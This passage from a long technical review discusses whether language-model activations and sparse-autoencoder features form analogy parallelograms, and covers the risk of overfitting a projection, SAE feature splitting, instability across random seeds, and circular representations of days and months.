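Lee, Song and colleagues also studied analogies between short stories, which are closer to Gentner's structure mapping than to a parallelogram. Each question had a source story, an analogous story on a different subject and a distractor that shared nouns with the source. A probe on the outputs of Qwen2.5's attention heads distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50% for guessing.

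They then compared the stories token by token, counting how often two tokens were each other's closest match. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose correctly, the source had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, and when it chose wrongly, the source had more with the distractor in most layers. The evidence is correlational because nobody changed the matches to see whether the choice would change. The matches could guide the model's choice or be a by-product of other things it does to understand the stories.

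## The search for parallelograms among sparse-autoencoder features

Most searches for parallelograms begin with words whose relation is already known, such as countries and their capitals. Li and colleagues tried to search without such words, using the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a model's activations. No one chooses which concepts the SAE includes, so if the features' decoder directions formed parallelograms, relations would appear in the geometry without anyone having picked the examples.

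The paper came out in 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025. Both abstracts report that the features contain "crystals" whose faces are parallelograms or trapezoids, but the search among the features found "mostly noise". The clean shapes came from the language model's activations for word pairs that other researchers had collected. They appeared only after a statistical method used the known relations to choose which directions to keep.

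### From differences to relations

The search has three steps:

1. Compute the difference between the decoder directions of every two features.
2. Group the differences with K-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Read each group as a relation. If B − A and D − C land in the same tight group, the features A, B, C and D form a parallelogram or something close to it.

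The same steps work on the language model's activations. The journal version calls the two kinds of result "SAE crystals" and "model crystals".

If the differences keep their original lengths, K-means groups those that agree in both length and direction, which gives parallelograms. If the researchers first rescale every difference to length 1, only direction counts, and the groups can also contain trapezoids. Their example is Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. In invented coordinates, Austria could be at (0, 0), Vienna at (0, 1), Switzerland at (2, 0) and Bern at (2, 2). The steps from country to capital, (0, 1) and (0, 2), are parallel but differ in length. The step between the countries, (2, 0), is not parallel to the step between the capitals, (2, 1). A trapezoid is therefore evidence of one shared direction, here "capital of", whereas a parallelogram has two.

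Li and colleagues call these directions function vectors, but they are ordinary offsets. Other researchers extract function vectors from attention heads, and those vectors have passed a causal test. Li and colleagues did not test whether adding their offsets to the model would make it name the capital.

The search is also much harder than it sounds. The SAEs in the paper mostly have about 16,000 features, which make roughly 130 million pairs. Even if an SAE had a separate feature for each of 200 countries and each of their capitals, only 200 of those pairs would be examples of "capital of". K-means assigns the difference for every pair to some group, so it returns groups even if the features contain no relations.

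Random vectors would produce groups too. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The differences *b* − *a* and *c* − *a* each have length √2 and their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 0.5 just because both start at *a*. Two differences with no vector in common have a cosine of zero. In word2vec, the offsets for inflection, the most regular type of relation that Fournier and colleagues measured there, had an average cosine of about 0.3. In a search through all the pairs, a real relation of that strength would stand out less than differences that merely share a feature, and every feature takes part in thousands of pairs.

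### Word length and other distractors

To find out why the search had failed, Li and colleagues examined the earliest layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Many SAE features there correspond to a single token, and their directions are often close to the model's activations. The researchers then studied the activations instead of the features, using word pairs from the dataset that Todd and colleagues had built for function vectors.

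These words did not form good parallelograms or trapezoids either. In the embedding layer, the first principal component of the differences (the direction along which they vary most) mainly reflected how much the two words' last tokens differed in length.

Differences in word length can easily keep the example with the two capitals from forming a parallelogram. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". Suppose that going from a country to its capital always adds 3 to one coordinate, and that each letter adds 0.5 to another. The two offsets are then (3, −0.5) and (3, −3.5), with a cosine of 0.77. Removing the length coordinate makes them identical.

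Li and colleagues call such directions distractor features and define them as features unrelated to the meaning of the text. Word length clearly fits this definition. But the journal version adds that some distractors had no clear linguistic interpretation. The definition is hard to apply to those, because they could be unrelated to meaning or could carry a part of it that the researchers didn't recognise.

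### How linear discriminant analysis works

To remove the distractors, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method for finding directions that separate labelled groups. Here the items are differences between words, and the label of each difference is its relation, such as "country to capital" or "English to French". For each direction *w*, LDA computes the ratio

variance between the averages of the groups along *w* / variance within the groups along *w*.

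The numerator is the signal and the denominator is the noise. LDA keeps the directions with the highest ratios and discards the rest.

Suppose two relations have equally many examples. Along the direction for word length, their average differences are 1 unit apart, and the differences within each relation have a standard deviation of 3. The variance between the averages is 0.25 and the variance within the groups is 9, so the ratio is about 0.03. Along another direction, the averages are 4 units apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the ratio is 4/0.25 = 16. If the variation in the two directions is uncorrelated, LDA keeps the second direction and drops word length, without needing any labels for word length.

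After this step, the differences formed much tighter clusters by relation, and the four words in the example came much closer to a trapezoid. LDA removes most of the space, although Li and colleagues describe the step as projecting onto a subspace perpendicular to the distractors, which suggests that it removes only a few directions. With ten relations, the group averages span at most nine dimensions, so LDA can find at most nine directions that separate the relations, out of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's activations. LDA keeps this small space because differences with the same label lie close together in it.

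The labels also change what the result means. K-means was supposed to discover relations from the geometry alone, but LDA is trained on pairs already labeled by relation, which makes it much like a probe. If its clusters held up on new pairs, they would show that the difference between two words' vectors carries information about their relation that a simple rule can read. This can be true even if the original space has no good parallelograms.

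### How the claims changed

The 2025 journal version attributes the problem to distractors less confidently than the 2024 version, changing "We found the reason" to "We believe the reason". The conclusions also changed, from saying that the crystals "get revealed" when the researchers project out the distractors to saying that they "may be revealed".

Elsewhere in the paper, claims stayed as strong or became stronger. The abstract still describes parallelograms and trapezoids as part of the structure of SAE features and says that LDA improves them, although the LDA experiment used activations rather than features. In the discussion of earlier work, the 2024 version said that the paper built on studies that had found parallelograms in language models. The journal version presents the paper itself as having found them "in sparse autoencoder representations". A reader who saw only the abstract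 and the related work would probably conclude that the search among the features had succeeded.

The paper's evidence about larger groups of features is much better, because the researchers used controls that have no counterpart in the search for parallelograms. They recorded which features were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens and grouped those that tended to occur together. They then trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its decoder direction and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. The classifier did better with the real directions than with random ones by 74 standard deviations. The researchers also clustered features by direction, and these clusters matched the groups better than clusters with shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. Features that occur together therefore tend to point in similar directions. Those for code and mathematics,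 for example, form one region.

### Why a fitted projection needs a held-out test

Dropping the right dimension can turn almost any four points into a parallelogram. Take four words with no meaningful relation and these invented coordinates:

- spoon (0, 0, 0)
- Tuesday (2, 1, 0)
- violin (0, 3, 1)
- gravel (2, 0, 1)

The offset from "spoon" to "Tuesday" is (2, 1, 0) and the offset from "violin" to "gravel" is (2, −3, 0), so the error of the analogy is B − A + C − D = (0, 4, 0). If we ignore the second coordinate, the points become (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). These form a rectangle, which makes "spoon is to Tuesday as violin is to gravel" an exact analogy.

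This works for many quadruples at once. Suppose we draw 1,000 quadruples of random vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Each quadruple has one error vector, and the 1,000 error vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions. If we project out those dimensions, at least 1,304 remain, and in them every quadruple is an exact parallelogram. The offsets typically keep about half their length, so the parallelograms don't collapse to points.

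New random quadruples are no more like parallelograms after the same projection. Their errors shrink by about 25%, but so do their offsets, so a typical error is still 1.4 times as long as an offset. We therefore learn nothing about the space from the projection's fit to the first 1,000 quadruples.

When the quadruples come from a list of pairs, far fewer dimensions have to be projected out to make the parallelograms exact. Fifty pairs make 1,225 quadruples, but the error of each quadruple is the difference between two of the 50 offsets, so all the errors together span at most 49 dimensions. Removing those dimensions leaves about 98% of the total and makes all 1,225 parallelograms exact, even if the pairs are nonsense. A large number of quadruples can therefore make it seem that there is more evidence than there is.

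LDA can overfit in much the same way, though it doesn't remove the error vectors one by one. If we assign 1,000 random vectors to ten groups, their deviations from the group averages span at most 990 dimensions. In the remaining 1,314 or more dimensions, the variance within the groups is zero, so LDA's ratio is infinite along any direction where the averages differ. Some versions of LDA add a small constant to the denominator, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Having more examples than dimensions rules out a perfect fit, but LDA can still overfit.

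Li and colleagues don't report how many word pairs they used to fit their LDA, and they don't mention testing the projection on held-out pairs. Without that information, the tight clusters in Gemma 2 2B after LDA are weak evidence, because LDA could have produced similar clusters from arbitrary labels. This doesn't show that the clusters came from overfitting.

A comparison between layers in the paper's appendix is somewhat stronger evidence. LDA separated the relations better in layer 12 than in the embedding layer, as measured by the silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. Both layers have 2,304 dimensions, so if the researchers used the same pairs, LDA nominally had the same room to overfit in both. The better separation in layer 12 may therefore reflect how the model represents the relations. It could also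 arise because the activations vary in more directions in that layer, which would give LDA more room to fit them.

### When irrelevant directions hide real structure

The explanation based on distractors is plausible. A language model stores a word's spelling, grammar and position in the same vector as its meaning. An approximate parallelogram can look much worse in one set of coordinates than in another, so it is reasonable to look for better coordinates, but the improvement needs to extend beyond the examples used to find them. Liu and colleagues' retuned GloVe space, for instance, modestly improved the fit to human ratings on word pairs held out of training.

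Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used attention heads in Llama 2 7B instead of fitting a projection to analogies. Earlier work had identified concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads, which copy the exact token. What a head copies depends on two of its weight matrices, whose product extracts from any activation the information that the head would pass on. Feucht and colleagues summed these products over 80 concept heads to make a "concept lens" and over 80 token heads to make a "token lens".

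They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, using word pairs from the 2013 word2vec test and from Todd and colleagues' dataset. They put a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", before each word to make its meaning clear. In the comparison reported in the abstract, the correct word was the nearest neighbour 80% of the time with the concept lens and 47% with the raw activations. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples.

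The lenses have many parameters, but nobody fitted them to these analogies, so the good results are unlikely to come from the kind of overfitting that makes "spoon" and "gravel" an analogy. Summing the matrices of all the model's attention heads did worse than the better of the two lenses for most relations, which shows that the choice of heads matters. The useful part of each lens is also small, since cutting the lens from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not reduce accuracy.

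The results also show that different relations have different distractors. The concept lens was best for capitals and family words, but the token lens was best for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both lenses worked for plural nouns, while only the token lens worked for verbs such as "search" and "searches". Information about a word's written form is a distractor for "capital of" but is most of what matters for "coding", so no single projection could be expected to remove the distractors for every relation.

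The 80% is not directly comparable with the word2vec scores. The candidates were only the words in the same task, not a whole vocabulary, which makes the test easier. But the input words seem to have counted as possible answers, since they often appeared among the wrong answers, and this makes the test harder. Feucht and colleagues also don't report how well a rule based only on closeness would do. A lens that discards spelling might both bring "Beijing" closer to "China" and make the offsets more parallel, and either change would raise the score.

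Even so, this result is better evidence than the clusters after LDA that unrelated information can hide regular offsets in a language model. It supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis of Gemma's activations. Feucht and colleagues did not use an SAE, so their result doesn't show that decoder directions contain parallelograms.

### Testing the decoder directions

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the search among decoder directions, successful or not. A fair test would not be difficult to design, though, because the published SAEs for Gemma 2 come with all their decoder directions. It could go as follows:

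1. Choose the relations and word pairs in advance. For each word, choose the SAE feature that responds to it most selectively in ordinary text, without looking at the feature's direction.
2. Split the pairs into a training set and a test set so that no word appears in both. Splitting the quadruples is not enough, because the same pair can turn up in many of them.
3. Fit any projection on the training pairs and apply it unchanged to the test pairs.
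4. Measure how parallel the test offsets are, how long their errors are compared with the offsets, and how often B − A + C leads to D among all the features. For the last measure, leave A, B and C in the list and compare the result with the rule that picks the feature closest to C.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting, on several kinds of scrambled data.

The test could also hold out whole relations, such as "currency of". If word length is a general distractor, removing the directions in which capitals and plurals vary too much should also help with currencies. Ordinary LDA would be a poor choice because it keeps only directions that separate the relations it was trained on, and might discard the one needed for "currency of". Removing a few noisy directions and keeping the rest would be better.

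Comparing against scrambled data matters partly because projection changes what counts as a high cosine. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions, but in nine dimensions their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.33. An average cosine of 0.3 between a handful of offsets would therefore be remarkable before LDA but could easily be chance afterwards. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed that random data can produce results like those published in an earlier study.

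Different ways of scrambling the data test different things:

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors replace the decoder directions | The number of vectors and their overall spread | Any link between a word and its position |
| Relation labels shuffled among the pairs | Every real offset | Which offsets share a relation |
| Second words shuffled within each relation | The groups of countries and of capitals | Which capital belongs to which country |

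The random vectors should have the same spread in each direction as the real ones. Li and colleagues found that the decoder directions vary much more along some axes than others, so random vectors spread equally in all directions would be too weak a control. Shuffling the second words of the pairs, as Fournier and colleagues did for word2vec, is the strictest control, because when countries and capitals form separate groups, even mismatched pairs can have nearly parallel offsets.

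Two studies of language models' activations show how much the choice of control matters. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used parallelism and cross-condition decoding, measures that Bernardi and colleagues had developed for monkeys. To estimate chance scores, the researchers randomly reordered the coordinates of the activations for each of eight conditions, using a different order for each condition. This preserves the set of values in each condition but destroys any direction that several conditions share. They then recomputed the scores with the same training and test examples and classifier settings. This control is sensible for testing a shared direction, but it would be too weak for "capital of". Reordering the coordinates separately for each word would also break up the groups of countries and capitals, so offsets could beat the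 control just because those groups are separate, without encoding which capital belongs to which country.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, gave six models lists of example pairs, such as countries and capitals. They described the activations by their 30 main principal components. For each component at each layer, they tried to predict the answer word's coordinate from the coordinates of the question word and the separator between them:

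answer = α · question + β · separator + γ.

Across the three best fits, the equation explained an average of 65% to 99% of the variance, depending on the model and the task. When the researchers shuffled the answers and repeated the selection, it never explained more than 2%. Overfitting is not a serious worry, because each equation has only three adjustable numbers and the researchers fitted it to 1,000 examples.

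But shuffling the answers separates each answer from its original prompt as well as breaking the relation. Neighbouring words in a prompt share context that affects their activations, and the model may already be predicting the answer when it reaches the separator. Lee and Vijayan partly addressed this by replacing the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompts, which again brought the fit close to zero. A stricter control would be to write the wrong capitals into the prompts, as in "Japan: Ottawa", and run the model again, so that the words share a context without having the right relation.

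Lee and Vijayan also altered the last token's activations along the three best components, which changed the model's answer in at least 70% of trials in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. An equally large change along the three worst components changed the answer in at most 25%. This is good evidence that the model depends on the best components, but not that it uses the equation, because Lee and Vijayan counted any change in the answer, whether or not the new answer was the one the equation would predict.

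Decoder directions that passed the geometric test would have to meet the same standard. Adding the average offset from country to capital to the activation for "Switzerland" should make the model more likely to continue with "Bern", not just with any capital or with something other than "Switzerland". But the geometric test has to come first, and it assumes that the SAE has one feature for "Switzerland" and another for "Bern".

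## How sparse autoencoders divide up a model's representations

A parallelogram can appear among an SAE's decoder directions only if the SAE has a separate feature for each corner. Whether it does depends on the language model and on the SAE's size, sparsity penalty and random starting values. The geometry among features could therefore come from the language model or from the SAE.

### One feature or two

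Suppose a model has four perpendicular directions of length 1, for male, female, common and royal, and represents each word as the sum of two of them:

- man = male + common = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- woman = female + common = (0, 1, 1, 0)
- king = male + royal = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- queen = female + royal = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The offsets woman − man and queen − king are both (−1, 1, 0, 0), so the words form an exact parallelogram. An SAE with four features could rebuild these vectors from single attributes or from combinations of attributes:

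| | Attribute dictionary | Combination dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | male, female, common, royal | male commoner, female commoner, male royal, female royal |
| How it rebuilds "queen" | female + royal | female royal |
| Active features per word | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of coefficients per word | 2 | 1.41 |
| Parallelogram among decoder directions | No | Yes |

Both dictionaries rebuild all four words without error, but the combination dictionary uses fewer active features and has a smaller sum of coefficients. Some SAEs limit the number of active features, and others penalise the sum of their coefficients, so training favours the combination dictionary in both cases, even if the model's later layers process gender and royalty separately.

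In the dictionary with one feature per word, the four decoder directions point the same way as the four words' representations and form the same parallelogram. In the attribute dictionary, the decoder directions are perpendicular to one another and no two of their offsets match. The parallelogram exists only among sums of features, such as female + royal. A search through differences between single features, like the one by Li and colleagues, would therefore find the parallelogram only in the first dictionary, even though both dictionaries describe the same model.

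An SAE could also store the offset as a feature. If its constant is the vector for "man", it needs only two features, the step from man to woman and the step from man to king. "Man" activates neither, "woman" and "king" activate one each, and "queen" activates both, so the average is one active feature per word. A real SAE's constant can't be fitted to just four words, but the SAE could have a general feature for people and other features that modify it. A search for matching differences between features would miss this arrangement too.

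With more attributes, representing each combination takes more features than representing each attribute separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small SAE represents three colours and three shapes with six features, while a larger one has nine, including one for "blue square". A parallelogram could therefore appear among the features just because someone trained a larger SAE.

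### Larger dictionaries

In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters.

To study such changes, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. They then inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If this made the reconstructed activations more accurate, the feature contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made them less accurate, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Features whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE tended to improve accuracy.

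By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Other features in the larger SAEs were similar to several features in a smaller one, as we would expect if a feature for "blue square" had replaced separate features for "blue" and "square".

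To take such combinations apart, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that rebuilds another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-features and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 decoder directions. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others.

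The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In a separate test, a language model read descriptions of a feature's meta-features and had to pick that feature's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options came from random features, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough. These results are good evidence that many features share parts, but nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, so the Einstein feature may include something that its meta-features don't capture.

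In the queen example, a meta-SAE could turn the combination dictionary back into the attribute dictionary. That wouldn't prove that the model works with single attributes, because a meta-SAE has its own sparsity penalty. To settle whether "female royal" is one unit or two, we have to look at how the model's later layers use the vector.

Duplicate features cause a different problem in a search for analogies. If an SAE has two nearly identical features for "king" and two for "queen", the offset from one "king" to one "queen" will nearly equal the offset from the other "king" to the other "queen", and the four features will form a very thin parallelogram that contains no analogy. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation tended to be more redundant and harder to interpret.

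### Different random seeds

Two SAEs of the same size can also differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

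The SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

How many features SAEs share depends on how they are trained. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was higher in SAEs of an older kind, which penalise the sum of the coefficients, than in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies had found that smaller SAEs of the older kind shared more than 90% of their features.

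Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features are far from independent in whether they recur across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. A parallelogram of four stable features would therefore usually survive a change of seed, whereas a parallelogram would have only about a 3% chance of surviving if features recurred independently at the 42% rate.

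The stable features also matter more. Removing a random sample of them made the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much worse, while removing a random sample of unstable features four times as large had only a small effect. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

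The unstable features did not recur individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. In the toy example, the attribute and combination dictionaries also cover the same four words with different directions. The shared part of the activation space was large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole space, so its recurrence doesn't identify any particular concept. But it does suggest that many features fail to recur because SAEs divide up the same information differently, not because the features store random noise.

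### A control with random networks

Researchers can see how much the features depend on the autoencoder by comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds. They can also train SAEs on an untrained network to find out how much the features depend on what the language model has learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their trained weights with random numbers, keeping the trained embeddings in one version. They then measured how well a language model could describe each SAE feature from examples and use that description to predict where else the feature would be active.

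The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. When every occurrence of a token instead got a new random embedding, scores fell to about chance. Many SAE features respond to a single token, and a random network still gives the same token similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a clear feature for "Monday" in a network that has learned nothing about days.

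Features in the later layers of trained models did respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks stayed specific to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove that SAEs have found what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it.

Random networks would also make a good control for parallelograms. Linear maps preserve exact parallelograms, so even random layers may pass one on from the embeddings. If four SAE features form a parallelogram in layer 12, the same pattern might appear in a network with the same trained embeddings but random weights everywhere else. The parallelogram would then not be evidence that layers 1 to 12 had learned anything about the relation.

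### Does a feature's position matter?

SAEs are based on the idea of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. The concepts interfere slightly with one another, but few are active at once, so the model can filter out the interference. In the standard account, a small nonzero cosine between two features is a side effect of having too few dimensions and has no meaning of its own.

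Some interpretability researchers argue that describing features one by one leaves out much of what matters, including how the features are arranged. Suppose an SAE rebuilt a model's activations perfectly and we could accurately describe every feature in words. We could then build a copy of the activation space in which each feature had a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The copy would have the same features, active on the same text, but features on related topics would no longer lie close together, and the days of the week would no longer lie in order around a circle. We could recover the positions by copying the decoder directions, but those millions of numbers don't explain the arrangement any more than the model's weights do.

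By the same argument, features could be a by-product of some other structure. In any space where position reflects meaning, sentences about blue boats will lie near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An SAE could find features for "blue" and "boat" in such a space even if the model computes with different units.

One reply is that superposition could allow for correlations between features. If the theory does this by specifying the cosine between every pair of directions, it describes the whole arrangement, except for a rotation, without explaining any of the interesting structure. A stricter version, in which only the total interference with each feature matters, conflicts with the evidence that related features cluster.

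Another reply is that striking shapes may be rare. One of the researchers who discovered the circles reported that, of about 2,000 groups of features they looked through from Mistral 7B, only the days and months stood out. The search may have missed others, since people were inspecting flat plots, where shapes with more dimensions are hard to recognise. Circles are also a natural way to do arithmetic that wraps around, so finding several of them doesn't mean other concepts have equally neat shapes.

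The argument that positions carry information seems right. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question, which has been studied most for the circles.

### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the circle of days is clear in these rebuilt vectors but much less obvious among the decoder directions. This is partly because a single feature may respond to several days with different strengths. The pattern therefore appears mainly in sums of features, as in the attribute dictionary.

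If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the offset from one day to the next changes direction by about 51 degrees at each step. The offset from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the offset from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the one from Thursday to Friday. But a single rotation, which is a linear map, takes every day to the next, so a model could represent "next" consistently without any parallelograms.

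Points on a circle can also form parallelograms that produce false analogies. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, January is opposite July and February is opposite August, so the offset from January to February equals the offset from August to July. Vector arithmetic would then give "January is to February as August is to July", although the first step goes forwards and the second goes backwards.

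To test whether models use the day and month circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do this arithmetic, so the circles alone don't give a model the ability. In models that can do it, changing the activations along the circle changes the answers. But a 2026 study of Llama, cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), found that the model answers such questions by ordinary base-10 addition and doesn't need the circle for the calculation.

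Gupta and colleagues asked whether the space between two days on the circle means anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "early" and "late" shift a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. The new experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, suggest otherwise:

- Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as phrases such as "late evening".
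- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.
- When a prompt was unsure between two days, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

Steering in an early layer also changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. In a late layer, the change was smoother, probably because activations there translate almost directly into output scores. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. But days are discrete, so this is weak evidence about how models represent continuous properties such as colour or temperature, and the steps arise partly because each day has its own output token.

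### Curves spread over many features

The choice between attributes and combinations also arises for circles, such as the days of the week. An SAE could have one feature for each day, with the seven decoder directions forming a ring. Or it could have two perpendicular features for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, with the constant shifted so that no coefficient is negative. The ring would then exist only in sums of the two features.

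In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied whether sparse autoencoders capture or tile manifolds in practice. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface along which a concept, such as temperature or the year, varies. The researchers call it capture when a few features jointly cover the whole manifold, and tiling when each feature covers a small part of it.

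They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tried to reconstruct each manifold from a limited number of features. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. All five SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant features rather than a compact set, which the paper calls dilution. On the curve for years, for example, some features responded to a particular last digit, so they activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

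This makes decoder directions a poor guide to which features belong together. Features that together represent a plane can be perpendicular, and features for distant parts of a curve may have dissimilar directions. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, cosines between decoder directions failed to separate the three groups. Measures of which features were active together, or tended not to be, did separate them. The test was small, however, and the method sometimes works, since Engels and colleagues found the features for days by comparing decoder directions.

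Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could also explain why features change with the seed, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces. That fits the finding that unstable features cover the same region in every SAE. But many of those features responded to spelling and punctuation, which are not obviously pieces of a curve.

### Circles from correlated words

A curved arrangement can be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced a circle of months from features that are linear by construction.

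They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million stretches of Wikipedia text. They then trained a simple autoencoder to compress each list into fewer numbers, such as 1,000, and rebuild it. Every word *i* has one direction *w*ᵢ, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The rebuilt value is

ReLU(|*w*ᵢ|² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words *j*, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference from the other words.

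Interference between word directions can help an autoencoder because words don't occur independently. If they did, interference would only cause errors, and the best arrangement would keep it small. "Christmas" often appears with "December", so a positive dot product between their directions lets "December" count as evidence for "Christmas". When all twelve months appear together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The autoencoder could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from the word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

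January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern. Co-occurrence therefore arranged the directions for the months in a circle, much as it produces parallelograms in word vectors. A linear rule could still recover the individual months almost perfectly, explaining 98% of their variance. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. The shape depends on both the text and how tightly the network has to compress its inputs.

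This autoencoder is far simpler than a language model, so it shows that correlated use is enough to produce a circle, but not that it produced the circles in GPT-2. Prieto and colleagues also describe shapes that need another explanation. They trained a network to predict whether one American city lies north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair occurred more often than any other. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

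The network also used the map. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%, about chance level. When correlations in the data can't explain a shape, the task is a more likely explanation. For the days of the week, either could explain the shape, because neighbouring days share contexts and models also learn calendar arithmetic.

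### Removing the same feature in different contexts

Even if a feature has a fixed direction and a clear meaning, its effect on the output can change, because later layers combine it with everything else in the activation.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how consistently SAE features affect next-token scores in Gemma 2 2B. They rebuilt an activation with an SAE, once with a given feature and once without it, and ran the rest of the model on both versions. The feature's effect in that context is the difference in the scores for all possible next tokens. They repeated this for up to 64 contexts per feature and checked whether the effects pointed in the same direction.

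They tested features involved in recalling which country a city is in, and features active across tasks such as copying words, following invented rules or translating. For the features tied to countries, they used three kinds of SAE:

| Features tested | Enough contexts to test | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 |
| Countries, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 |
| Countries, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 |
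| Copying, rules and translation, all SAEs | 239 | 3 |

Depending on the SAE, another 14% to 36% of the country features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions. The remaining features' effects were too scattered to classify or matched none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

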